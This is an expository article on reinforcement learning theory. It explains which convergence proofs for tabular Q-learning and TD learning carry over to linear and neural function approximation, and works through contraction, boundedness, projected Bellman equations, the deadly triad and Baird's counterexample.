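# From tables to function approximation in reinforcement learning: which convergence proofs carry over and which do not

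## What the tabular theorems prove and what their proofs use

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. Many algorithms estimate how much reward can be expected from each situation, or state, and use the estimates to choose actions. The classical convergence proofs concern tabular methods, which store a separate number for every state or state-action pair. Most practical problems have far too many states for a table, so the algorithms in use rely on function approximation, which computes values from a parameter vector that is usually much shorter than the table would be. Some steps of the tabular proofs still hold with function approximation and others do not, depending on which property of the table each step uses.

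### Decision processes, values and updates

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states $s$, a finite set of actions $a$, probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, rewards $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, the total discounted reward cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

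A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards. Its Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The optimal Q-function $Q^*$ is the largest that any policy achieves. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state $s$.

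Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates $V^\pi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes one entry:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ contains another estimate, a practice that goes by the name of bootstrapping. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, aims at $Q^*$ directly:

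$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

TD learning in this form is on-policy because it evaluates the policy that generates the data. Q-learning is off-policy because the maximum in its target selects the greedy policy's action, whatever the agent does.

With several agents the model becomes a Markov game, in which the joint action sets every player's reward and the next state. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The Nash gap measures the distance from that condition:

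$$\sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$. It is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The theorems below concern a single agent and fix $p$ and $r$ once and for all. A player who treats the other players as part of the environment loses that, because the transition probabilities move whenever the others learn.

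### Features and parameters

Linear function approximation describes each pair by a feature vector $x(s,a)$ and sets $Q_w(s,a) = x(s,a)^\top w$. Linear Q-learning computes the same bracket as before, the TD error $\delta$, and applies it to the parameters:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,x(s,a), \qquad \delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') - Q_w(s,a).$$

Linear TD does the same with state features $x(s)$ and without the maximum. With a neural network, $Q_w(s,a)$ is a nonlinear function of $w$ instead of a weighted sum, and the update uses the gradient $\nabla_w Q_w(s,a)$ in place of $x(s,a)$.

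A table is a special case of linear function approximation in which each state-action pair has a one-hot feature vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. The weight vector $w$ is then the table, and the linear update changes a single entry. So every theorem about linear methods includes a tabular theorem, and the question is what happens when the features overlap.

### The theorem

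*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave the first full proof that tabular Q-learning converges. The theorem assumes a finite MDP with bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$. It also assumes that, for every state-action pair $(s,a)$, the step sizes at its successive visits have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, $Q_t(s,a)$ converges to $Q^*(s,a)$ for every pair.

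Two more proofs soon followed. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, allowed unbounded random rewards as long as their variance is finite, and covered some undiscounted problems. Tsitsiklis also noticed that the original proof implicitly treats the step sizes as deterministic, which rules out exploration that depends on past experience. The new proof removes this restriction. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, reduced the convergence question to two conditions on the update. The expected update must shrink the error in a maximum norm, possibly weighted, and the variance of the update may grow no faster than the square of the error. Their theorem also covers TD learning.

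The ingredients are much the same in both of these later proofs, and one can take them separately.

### Contraction and the fixed point

Let $m_Q(s')$ be the best entry that table $Q$ holds for state $s'$. The averaged target of Q-learning is then an operator on tables, the Bellman operator:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,m_Q(s')\,\big],$$

where the expectation averages over the successor states $s'$ that can follow $s$ and $a$, each weighted by its transition probability.

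Measure the distance between two tables by the maximum norm $\|Q - Q'\|_\infty$, the largest difference in any entry. In a given state $s'$, the best entry of $Q$ and the best entry of $Q'$ cannot differ by more than this. Averaging over $s'$ cannot enlarge the difference, the rewards cancel, and the factor $\gamma$ remains:

$$\|TQ - TQ'\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|Q - Q'\|_\infty.$$

So $T$ is a contraction in the maximum norm. The proof does not depend on how the agent gathers its data, because this norm gives rare and frequent state-action pairs equal weight.

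By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one table satisfies $TQ = Q$, and applying $T$ repeatedly converges to it from any starting table. A separate argument shows that this table is optimal. Let $T^\pi$ be the operator that replaces the maximum in $T$ with the average over the actions of $\pi$. Since an average never exceeds a maximum, $Q^\pi = T^\pi Q^\pi \le TQ^\pi$ in every entry. $T$ preserves such inequalities, so applying it repeatedly gives $Q^\pi \le T^n Q^\pi$. The right-hand side tends to the fixed point as $n$ grows, so no policy does better than the fixed point. The policy that is greedy with respect to the fixed point achieves it, because the average and the maximum are equal for that policy.

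The argument applies $T$ arbitrarily many times and assumes that every intermediate result can be represented exactly. This always holds for a full table, but it usually fails when ten parameters represent the values of a million state-action pairs. Two assumptions in the literature partly restore it. Realizability is the assumption that the features or network can represent the true value function exactly. Bellman completeness is the stronger assumption that the Bellman update of every representable function is also representable. A table satisfies both, so neither appears in the tabular theorems. The section on coverage explains when completeness is needed.

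### Sampling noise

The agent does not know $p$ and cannot compute $TQ$. It sees one successor state, and its target equals $(TQ)(s,a) + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero given everything that happened before. To follow the noise by itself, Tsitsiklis studies the recursion

$$W \leftarrow (1-\alpha)W + \alpha\,\xi.$$

If $\alpha = 1/n$ at the $n$-th visit, $W$ is the average of the first $n$ noise terms, and with a common variance $\sigma^2$ its variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The general step-size conditions preserve two properties of this example. The steps sum to infinity, which removes the effect of the starting value, and their squares have a finite sum, which keeps the total injected variance finite, so the average converges. A constant step also removes the effect of the starting value, but it does not keep the total injected variance finite, and it leaves a residual error. *Non-Asymptotic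 Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) bounds this error in mean square by a term proportional to the step.

The conditions guarantee that the estimates converge, but they guarantee very little about how fast. In a problem with one state, one action that leads back to it, reward 0, and step $1/n$, the $n$th update multiplies the entry by $1 - (1-\gamma)/n$, so after $n$ updates the starting error has shrunk roughly by the factor $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a tenfold reduction takes about five billion updates, even though the problem has no noise. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) excludes the plain $1/n$ step from its error bounds for this reason and uses a rescaled step instead, such as $1/(1+(1-\gamma)n)$.

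The averaging argument is also circular as it stands. The noise $\xi$ contains $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so its variance can grow with the square of the largest entry of $Q$. The argument works if that variance is bounded, which holds if the table is bounded, but we have not yet shown that the table is bounded.

### Why the table stays bounded

For bounded rewards this takes two lines. Rewrite the update of the visited entry as

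$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,].$$

When $0 \le \alpha \le 1$, the new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and the target. Let $B = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and suppose every entry of the table lies in $[-B, B]$. The target is then at most $r_{\max} + \gamma B$ in absolute value, which equals $B$ because $r_{\max} = (1-\gamma)B$. The new entry therefore also lies in $[-B, B]$, and the other entries don't change. By induction, all entries stay in $[-B, B]$ after every update.

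If any starting entry exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the same two lines hold with $C = \max(B, \|Q_0\|_\infty)$ in place of $B$. Gosavi's *Boundedness of Iterates in Q-Learning* gives a similar induction with a looser constant, $M/(1-\gamma)$, where $M$ is the maximum of $r_{\max}$ and the starting values. For $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and starting entries of 10, that constant is 100, while $C$ is 10.

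The induction requires only bounded rewards, step sizes of at most one, and an update that leaves the other entries unchanged. It holds on every run, not just with probability 1, and it needs no decreasing step sizes, no statistical assumption about the samples, and no visits to any particular pair. Tsitsiklis allowed unbounded rewards, so he could not use this argument and had to prove boundedness as a separate theorem. His proof rescales the noise by the current size of the table, shows that the rescaled noise averages out, and derives a contradiction from assuming that the table grows without limit. Other treatments assume boundedness, as does the convergence lemma behind Q-learning in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). That assumption is harmless for a table, since the induction proves it, but anyone who reuses such a lemma for another representation has to establish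 boundedness another way.

### Infinitely many visits

Watkins and Dayan wrote that the most important condition of their theorem is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that the step-size condition already implies this, because step sizes of at most one can sum to infinity for a state-action pair only if the agent visits that pair infinitely often. For example, if the agent updates an entry only ten times with step size ½, the entry retains a share of $2^{-10}$ of its starting value forever.

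Coverage also sets the speed. Suppose the data visit pair $i$ with long-run frequency $d_i$. On average, one unit step then replaces the table $Q$ by $D\,TQ + (I-D)Q$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the frequencies. At pair $i$, a fraction $d_i$ of the error shrinks by $\gamma$ and the rest stays as it was, so in the maximum norm the whole map contracts with factor

$$1 - d_{\min}(1-\gamma),$$

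as Chen and Maguluri also record. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a rarest pair that comes up once in a thousand steps, the factor is 0.99999. With $d_{\min} = 0$ it is 1, and the averaged map is only a non-expansion with many fixed points, one for each arbitrary value in the unvisited entry.

Chen and Maguluri use this factor alone to derive a sample requirement that grows as $d_{\min}^{-3}$ for independent samples. They remark that their general method does not use special properties of Q-learning, such as the bounded table. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) gives a more specialised analysis, which reduces the accuracy-dependent part of the requirement to order $1/(d_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2)$ for accuracy $\varepsilon$, up to logarithms. This result holds for the ordinary algorithm with a constant step.

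It also matters that the state space is finite. *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (2025) includes simulations of Q-learning on a load-balancing problem with no upper limit on the number of waiting jobs. That number appeared to drift upward indefinitely, with both constant and decreasing step sizes. If it tends to infinity, the agent visits each state only finitely often, so the theorem does not apply, because it requires infinitely many visits to each state.

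### How the pieces fit together

Tsitsiklis assembles them with a sequence of shrinking boxes. Boundedness provides a first box: the error $\|Q_t - Q^*\|_\infty$ never exceeds some $D_0$. Now suppose the error stays below $D_k$ from some time on. By contraction, every target from then on lies within $\gamma D_k$ of the optimal value, apart from noise. The averaged noise eventually stays below $\gamma\epsilon D_k$. Infinitely many visits, with steps that sum to infinity, erase whatever the entries held before. So from some later time on the error stays below

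$$D_{k+1} = \gamma(1+2\epsilon)\,D_k.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough that $\gamma(1+2\epsilon) < 1$, repeating this step shrinks the boxes to $Q^*$. Without any one of the ingredients, the induction fails at an identifiable line of the proof.

Watkins and Dayan had used a different argument, in which each experience is written on a card and the cards form a deck in order of time. To take action $a$ in state $s$ at level $n$ of the deck, one searches downwards for cards that record this pair and accepts each with probability equal to its step size. One then collects the reward on the first accepted card and continues from its successor state, using only the cards beneath. The deck defines a decision process whose optimal values at level $n$ are exactly the Q-learning table after $n$ updates. As the deck grows, its rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real process, and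 so do its optimal values. This proof is perhaps the hardest to extend to function approximation, because the exact match with the Q-learning table depends on each card affecting only one entry. Watkins and Dayan warned that their description assumes a look-up table, and that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

### One update, many values

Take the linear update and ask what it does to some other pair $j$ when the agent has just visited pair $i$. Since $w$ changes by $\alpha\,\delta\,x_i$, the value of $j$ changes by

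$$\Delta Q_w(j) = \alpha\,\delta\;x_j^\top x_i.$$

With one-hot features, the inner product is 1 for $j = i$ and 0 otherwise. With overlapping features, one sample changes the value of every pair whose features are not orthogonal to $x_i$. For a neural network, the same formula holds to first order in the step, with gradients in place of features.

Writing $y_i$ for the target at pair $i$, the new value of $j$ is

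$$Q_w(j) + \alpha\,(x_j^\top x_i)\,[\,y_i - Q_w(i)\,].$$

This adds a correction computed for $i$ to $Q_w(j)$, so the result is not a weighted average of $Q_w(j)$ and a target for $j$. If $Q_w(j)$ was already at the edge of the box, the correction can push it outside.

An example needs only two states, A and B, with one action each. State A has the single feature 1 and state B has the single feature 2, so their values are $w$ and $2w$. A leads to B with reward 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. We start at $w = 1$, so the values are 1 and 2, and update A once with $\alpha = 0.5$. The target is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

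| | value of A | value of B |
|---|---|---|
| before the update | 1 | 2 |
| after, with a table | 1.4 | 2 |
| after, with the shared parameter | 1.4 | 2.8 |

All rewards are zero here, so the tabular bound $C$ is 2, but the shared parameter pushes the value of B above it in a single step. The value of A changes exactly as it does in the table, while B's value rises even though no sample gave information about it. If the update is repeated, the table's entry for A converges to 1.8. The shared parameter instead grows by a factor of 1.4 each time, because every increase in A's value also raises A's target. Whether updates at B undo this growth depends on how often the data visit B, which the next section discusses in terms of contraction.

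Convexity can also fail at the visited pair itself, where the old value has weight $1 - \alpha\|x_i\|^2$. For a feature of 2 and $\alpha = 0.5$, that weight is $-1$. A small enough step size fixes this, but not the movement at B, since any positive step size pushes B's value above 2.

The two-line induction therefore no longer applies under function approximation, and boundedness has to come from a change to the algorithm or from a much harder argument. One crude remedy is ball projection, which pulls the parameter vector back into a ball of fixed radius after an update. Tsitsiklis had already suggested a similar projection for the undiscounted tabular case, where boundedness is also in doubt.

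### Stochastic approximation and the mean flow

Q-learning and TD learning, with or without a table, are instances of stochastic approximation, the general method of solving an equation from noisy evaluations. Each has the form

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t\,[\,h(w_t) + \text{noise}\,],$$

where $h(w)$ is the average update at $w$. When the steps are small, $w$ hardly moves during a long run of samples, so the noise terms largely cancel and the path follows the ordinary differential equation $\dot w = h(w)$. This is the mean flow. One can picture the algorithm as a noisy numerical solution of the equation, with $\alpha_t$ as the time increment. If the flow leads to a single point from everywhere, and the iterates stay bounded, the algorithm converges to that point.

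For tabular Q-learning the mean flow is $\dot Q = D(TQ - Q)$. At the entry with the largest error $e$, contraction keeps $TQ$ within $\gamma e$ of the optimum, so the error there falls at a rate of at least $d_{\min}(1-\gamma)e$. The maximum-norm error is therefore a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that falls along the path and so proves stability. For linear TD the mean flow is $\dot w = Aw + b$ with

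$$A = X^\top D(\gamma P - I)X,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the feature vectors, $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and $D$ now holds state frequencies. Everything depends on $A$. No maximum norm is in sight.

Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to derive boundedness from the flow as well. Their test forms $h(cw)/c$ and lets $c$ grow. The iterates stay bounded with probability 1 if the limiting flow leads to the origin, $h$ is Lipschitz, the noise has mean zero and a variance that grows at most quadratically, and the step sizes satisfy the usual conditions. For tabular Q-learning, the scaling removes the rewards and leaves the same contraction with fixed point 0, so the test succeeds. For linear TD, it removes $b$ and leaves $\dot w = Aw$. The test does not rely on convex combinations,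 so it can still be applied when the features overlap, though the scaled flow may fail it.

Tsitsiklis had reservations about using the flow for Q-learning, since it presupposes well-defined long-run frequencies for the state-action pairs. Working directly with the noisy steps presents a different difficulty, because such a proof is easier with a smooth Lyapunov function and the maximum norm is not smooth. Tsitsiklis gave this as one reason the classical theory did not apply easily to Q-learning, and Jaakkola and colleagues had to extend an older theorem of Aryeh Dvoretzky to cover Q-learning.

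### A machine-checked proof of both cases

In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved that tabular Q-learning and linear TD converge with probability 1, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Zhang was partly motivated by problems in the flow-based literature, and lists a published result on off-policy learning that was withdrawn in an erratum and a major gap in the first edition of a standard textbook. Both theorems assume that samples come from a single trajectory of an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain under a fixed policy, with step sizes $\alpha_t = (t+2)^{-\nu}$ and $2/3 < \nu < 1$. Linear TD also needs linearly independent features.

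The formalisation is useful here because it puts the two proofs into one frame and so isolates the place where they differ. They share four steps:

- Both algorithms become the same recursion, an average update plus noise.
- Half the squared distance to the limit, in a $p$-norm $\left(\sum_i |x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$ with $p \ge 2$, serves as the Lyapunov function. It is smooth, and for large $p$ it comes close to the maximum norm.
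- Successive samples from a trajectory depend on one another, so the proof groups the updates into blocks between chosen times, which Zhang calls anchors. Each block's error splits into a part with mean zero and a remainder of the order of the squared block step. The restriction on $\nu$ comes from this device and has no deeper meaning.
- A special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem finishes the argument. If a non-negative quantity $z$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[z_{n+1}\,|\,\text{past}] \le (1-\beta_n)z_n + C\beta_n^2$, where the $\beta_n$ sum to infinity and their squares do not, then $z_n$ tends to 0 with probability 1.

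Neither proof assumes that the iterates are bounded. Once the step sizes are small enough, the decrease in the Lyapunov function outweighs the growth of the noise, so each proof establishes boundedness along with convergence. Both proofs therefore depend on the average update lowering the Lyapunov function at a rate proportional to its current value.

The two proofs establish this inequality differently. For linear TD, Zhang takes $p = 2$, and the inequality holds because on-policy data make $A$ negative definite. For Q-learning, it follows from the maximum-norm contraction, with a factor $\gamma'$ that includes the visit frequencies, provided that $\gamma' n^{1/p} < 1$ for a table of $n$ entries. This can require a very large $p$. For 100 state-action pairs with equal visit frequencies and $\gamma = 0.9$, the contraction factor given earlier is 0.999, so $p$ must exceed about 4,600. The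 convergence proof still works with such a large $p$, but the size of $p$ suggests why proving convergence rates requires more precise methods.

Zhang notes that Dvoretzky's theorem can handle a version of tabular Q-learning but not linear TD, so the shared framework improves on the proofs of the 1990s. It still does not cover linear Q-learning, which combines the maximum from tabular Q-learning with the shared parameters of linear TD. In general, the average update of linear Q-learning is neither a maximum-norm contraction nor governed by a negative definite matrix. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) studies both versions of Q-learning under exploratory policies that change as the agent learns. It proves that the tabular version converges to $Q^*$, but for the linear version it proves convergence only to a bounded set.

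## Contraction and the choice of norm

The word "projection" has two meanings here. Ball projection, the remedy mentioned in the previous section, is an optional safeguard that acts on the parameter vector. The section on imposed bounds covers it. Feature projection replaces a value function with the closest function that the features can represent. It is unavoidable under function approximation unless Bellman completeness holds.

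"Closest" presupposes a norm. A least-squares fit to data uses the weighted norm,

$$\|V\|_D^2 = \sum_s d(s)\,V(s)^2,$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of the data that comes from state $s$. If the features are linearly independent under these weights, the feature projection is the matrix $\Pi = X(X^\top D X)^{-1}X^\top D$. The natural hope is to save the tabular proof by applying the Bellman operator $T$, then $\Pi$, and showing that the composition $\Pi T$ contracts.

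### Two norms that do not match

In the weighted norm, $\Pi$ is a non-expansion. It keeps the part of a difference $V - V'$ that the features can represent and discards the part orthogonal to them. By the Pythagorean theorem, this cannot lengthen the vector. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the property for closed linear subspaces, with the norm and the projection defined by the same weights.

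The maximum norm offers no such guarantee. Take the states A and B of the previous section, with features 1 and 2, and let the data visit them equally often. The projection of $(v_A, v_B)$ is then $w\,(1, 2)$ with

$$w = \frac{v_A + 2v_B}{5}.$$

Least-squares projection onto the multiples of $(1, 2)$ sends $(1, 1)$ to $(0.6, 1.2)$, so the largest entry grows by 20%. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bellman operator multiplies the maximum-norm distance between two value functions by at most 0.9, and the projection multiplies it by at most 1.2. The product of these bounds is 1.08, which is too large to prove that the combined operator is a contraction in the maximum norm.

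Switching to the weighted norm makes the projection nonexpansive, but the Bellman operator may no longer be a contraction. Suppose state A leads to B and B leads back to itself. The transition matrix $P$ then maps $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, which raises the weighted norm from $\sqrt{0.5}$ to 1. Even after multiplying by $\gamma = 0.9$, the norm grows by a factor of about 1.27. Each operator has the required property in one of the norms, but a proof needs a single norm in which both do.

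### On-policy data supply the common norm

The argument that resolves this for policy evaluation comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. Suppose the agent follows the policy it evaluates, so that $d$ is the stationary distribution of the chain: if today's state has distribution $d$, so does tomorrow's. Each row of $P$ is a probability distribution and squaring is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

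$$\|PV\|_D^2 = \sum_s d(s)\Big(\sum_{s'} p(s'|s)V(s')\Big)^2 \le \sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'} p(s'|s)V(s')^2 = \sum_{s'} d(s')V(s')^2 = \|V\|_D^2.$$

The second equality follows from stationarity. Hence $T^\pi$ contracts with factor $\gamma$ in the weighted norm. Since $\Pi$ is a non-expansion in the same norm, $\Pi T^\pi$ also contracts with factor $\gamma$. By Banach's theorem, the projected Bellman equation $Xw = \Pi T^\pi Xw$ has exactly one solution $w^*$.

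In principle one could reach $w^*$ by applying $\Pi T^\pi$ over and over, as *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) notes, but TD learning takes small noisy steps instead. The missing link is the mean-flow matrix of the previous section, $A = X^\top D(\gamma P - I)X$. For any $v$, write $V = Xv$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the bound on $PV$ give

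$$v^\top A v = \gamma\,\langle V, PV\rangle_D - \|V\|_D^2 \le -(1-\gamma)\,\|V\|_D^2.$$

So $A$ is negative definite, and the squared distance $\|w - w^*\|^2$ decreases along the flow. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved convergence with probability 1 along a single infinite trajectory of an irreducible aperiodic chain with a finite or infinite state space.

They also bounded the error of the limit. The true value function $V^\pi$ satisfies $T^\pi V^\pi = V^\pi$, so $Xw^* - \Pi V^\pi = \Pi T^\pi Xw^* - \Pi T^\pi V^\pi$, which is at most $\gamma\|Xw^* - V^\pi\|_D$ in norm. Pythagoras then gives

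$$\|Xw^* - V^\pi\|_D^2 \le \gamma^2\,\|Xw^* - V^\pi\|_D^2 + \|\Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\|_D^2,$$

and therefore

$$\|Xw^* - V^\pi\|_D \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;\|\Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\|_D.$$

The last norm is the smallest error that any choice of parameters could achieve. The factor is 2.3 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 7.1 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The triangle inequality alone would give a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 and 100 for the same values of $\gamma$.

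Longer targets strengthen the contraction. TD($\lambda$) mixes targets that span one, two, three or more steps, with weights that decay by a factor $\lambda$ with each extra step. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the contraction factor for constant $\lambda$ as $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which is 0.47 when $\gamma = \lambda = 0.9$. When $\lambda$ varies, according to *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning* (2017), composing the operator with the projection usually does not give a contraction unless one chooses the norm to make it one, even with on-policy data.

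### When the data have other weights

In the two-state chain, all rewards are zero and the true values are zero, which $w = 0$ represents exactly. If the data visit A and B equally often, the mean update is

$$\tfrac12\big[\,1\cdot(2\gamma - 1) + 2\cdot(2\gamma - 2)\,\big]\,w = 0.5\,(6\gamma - 5)\,w.$$

For $\gamma > 5/6$ this has the same sign as $w$, so the parameter diverges however small the step size. The projection stretches by a factor of 1.2 and discounting shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$, so the threshold is where $1.2\gamma = 1$. The weighted-norm argument already fails at $\gamma = 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, so for $\gamma$ between 0.71 and 0.83 the algorithm still converges but this argument no longer proves it.

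The chain enters B and stays there, so in the long run on-policy data come entirely from B, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the mean update is $2(1.8 - 2)w = -0.4w$. Adding a small probability of returning from B to A makes the chain irreducible and barely changes this number. In general, if a share $q$ of the data comes from A, the mean update is $(1.2q - 0.4)w$, and the parameter diverges if $q$ exceeds one third. This answers the question left open in the previous section, since updates at B undo the growth if they make up at least two thirds of the data.

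Divergence here needs the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the "deadly triad". Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats it as the central challenge for the theory. The example has only one action, so "off-policy" refers to the state frequencies. Removing any one member restores convergence:

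| Variant at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Mean update |
|---|---|
| shared parameter, bootstrapped target, equal visits | $+0.2\,w$ |
| on-policy visits instead | $-0.4\,w$ |
| observed return (zero) as the target instead | $-2.5\,w$ |
| table instead of the shared parameter | both entries tend to 0 |

Leemon Baird's counterexample of 1995 is less easily blamed on poor features. In the seven-state version now common in textbooks, six upper states have values $2w_i + w_8$, the lower state has value $w_7 + 2w_8$, and the policy under evaluation always moves to the lower state. Rewards are zero and the updates weight all seven states equally. Let $U$ be the average value of the upper states and $L$ the value of the lower one. Working out the mean flow gives

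$$7\,\dot U = -10\,U + (12\gamma - 2)\,L, \qquad 7\,\dot L = -12\,U + (17\gamma - 5)\,L.$$

A linear system in two variables is unstable when its trace is positive. The trace here is proportional to $17\gamma - 15$, so the values diverge for $\gamma$ above $15/17$, or about 0.88.

The seven feature vectors are linearly independent, so they can represent every value function on the seven states. Projection onto the features therefore changes nothing, and $\Pi T^\pi$ equals $T^\pi$, which contracts in the maximum norm, yet TD still diverges. Each TD step changes the values by $XX^\top D(T^\pi V - V)$. The matrix $XX^\top$ is the identity for a table, but here it mixes the errors of different states. A contraction in the weighted norm would still ensure convergence despite this mixing, because the norm and the update use the same weights $D$. The proof of negative definiteness relied on this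 link, which the maximum norm lacks.

### Iterating the operator and learning from samples

Projected value iteration applies $\Pi T$ in full at every step. Methods with target networks approximate it, as a later section explains. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, write the averaged update of linear Q-learning as a partial step towards the result of that iteration:

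$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \alpha\,X^\top D X\,\big(w_{k+1}^{\text{proj}} - w_k\big),$$

where $w_{k+1}^{\text{proj}}$ is where one full application of $\Pi T$ would land from $w_k$. The two procedures have the same fixed points, but either can converge where the other diverges.

One of their examples uses the same two-state chain with features 1 and $-10$, data shares of 0.99 and 0.01, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Projected value iteration multiplies the parameter by $-8.01/1.99 \approx -4.03$ each time, so the parameter changes sign and grows at every iteration. Linear Q-learning multiplies it by $1 - 10\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ it reaches zero in one step. Both methods move the parameter toward zero, but the full iteration overshoots and small steps do not.

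In another example, projected value iteration converges but linear Q-learning diverges. The example has one state, one action that leads back to it, and the feature 10. Projected value iteration multiplies the parameter by 0.9. Linear Q-learning again multiplies it by $1 - 10\alpha$, which is $-4$ for the chosen step size, $\alpha = 0.5$. Any step size below 0.2 would make Q-learning converge, so the disagreement is little evidence about the method. With a single parameter, a small enough step size always works when projected value iteration converges. With several parameters it may not. In Baird's example, exact value iteration converges but no step size makes TD converge.

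### What the maximum does to the on-policy argument

Suppose now that the agent runs Q-learning while following a fixed behaviour policy $b$, and that $D$ holds the stationary frequencies $d(s)\,b(a|s)$ of the state-action pairs. Let $\Delta = Q - Q'$. For the evaluation operator of $b$, Jensen's inequality and stationarity lead to $\sum_s d(s)\sum_a b(a|s)\,\Delta(s,a)^2$, which is $\|\Delta\|_D^2$. For the operator with the maximum, the best available bound on the difference at a successor state is the largest difference over actions, so the same steps end at

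$$\sum_s d(s)\,\max_a \Delta(s,a)^2.$$

A maximum can be up to $1/b_{\min}$ times the average under $b$, where $b_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that $b$ gives to any action. The operator therefore multiplies distances in the weighted norm by at most $\gamma/\sqrt{b_{\min}}$. With two equally likely actions, this factor is below one only for $\gamma < 0.71$, and with ten, only for $\gamma < 0.32$. A problem with one state and two equally likely actions attains the bound, because the tables $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ are $\sqrt{0.5}$ apart and their updates are $\gamma$ apart.

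Smoothing the maximum does not solve this problem. The soft Bellman operator replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Kang proves that this operator contracts in the maximum norm, but the proof still bounds the change at a successor state by the largest difference over actions.

Letting the agent act greedily would make the data match the maximum, but the greedy policy changes with $w$, and so do the stationary distribution and the norm. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analyse this problem for SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning whose target uses the next action the agent actually takes. With finitely many states and a fixed minimum of exploration, linear SARSA converges if the policy's Lipschitz constant with respect to $w$ is small enough. The negative definite matrix pulls the parameters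 inward by a fixed amount, while the drift of the distribution pushes them back by an amount proportional to that constant. As exploration vanishes, the policy approaches the greedy one, which changes discontinuously when a different action becomes the highest-valued, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Averagers keep the maximum norm

One way to preserve the contraction is to restrict the approximator, as Geoffrey Gordon did in 1995 with a class of methods called averagers. An averager sets each fitted value to a weighted average of the target values, possibly plus a fixed constant. The weights $k(s,j)$ are non-negative, sum to at most one, and do not depend on the targets. If no target changes by more than $\epsilon$, no fitted value does either. The fit is therefore a non-expansion in the maximum norm, and its composition with $T$ contracts with factor $\gamma$, so the convergence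 proof holds with the maximum over actions and for any distribution of data.

State aggregation, the simplest case, groups states into clusters and gives each cluster one value. The feature projection is then the weighted mean within each cluster. Each state's feature vector is one-hot over clusters, so a sample changes only one parameter, and the two-line boundedness proof for tables carries over unchanged. Soft aggregation lets a state belong to several clusters in fixed proportions. Melo and colleagues point out that such methods also update one component at a time and use non-negative features that sum to one at every state.

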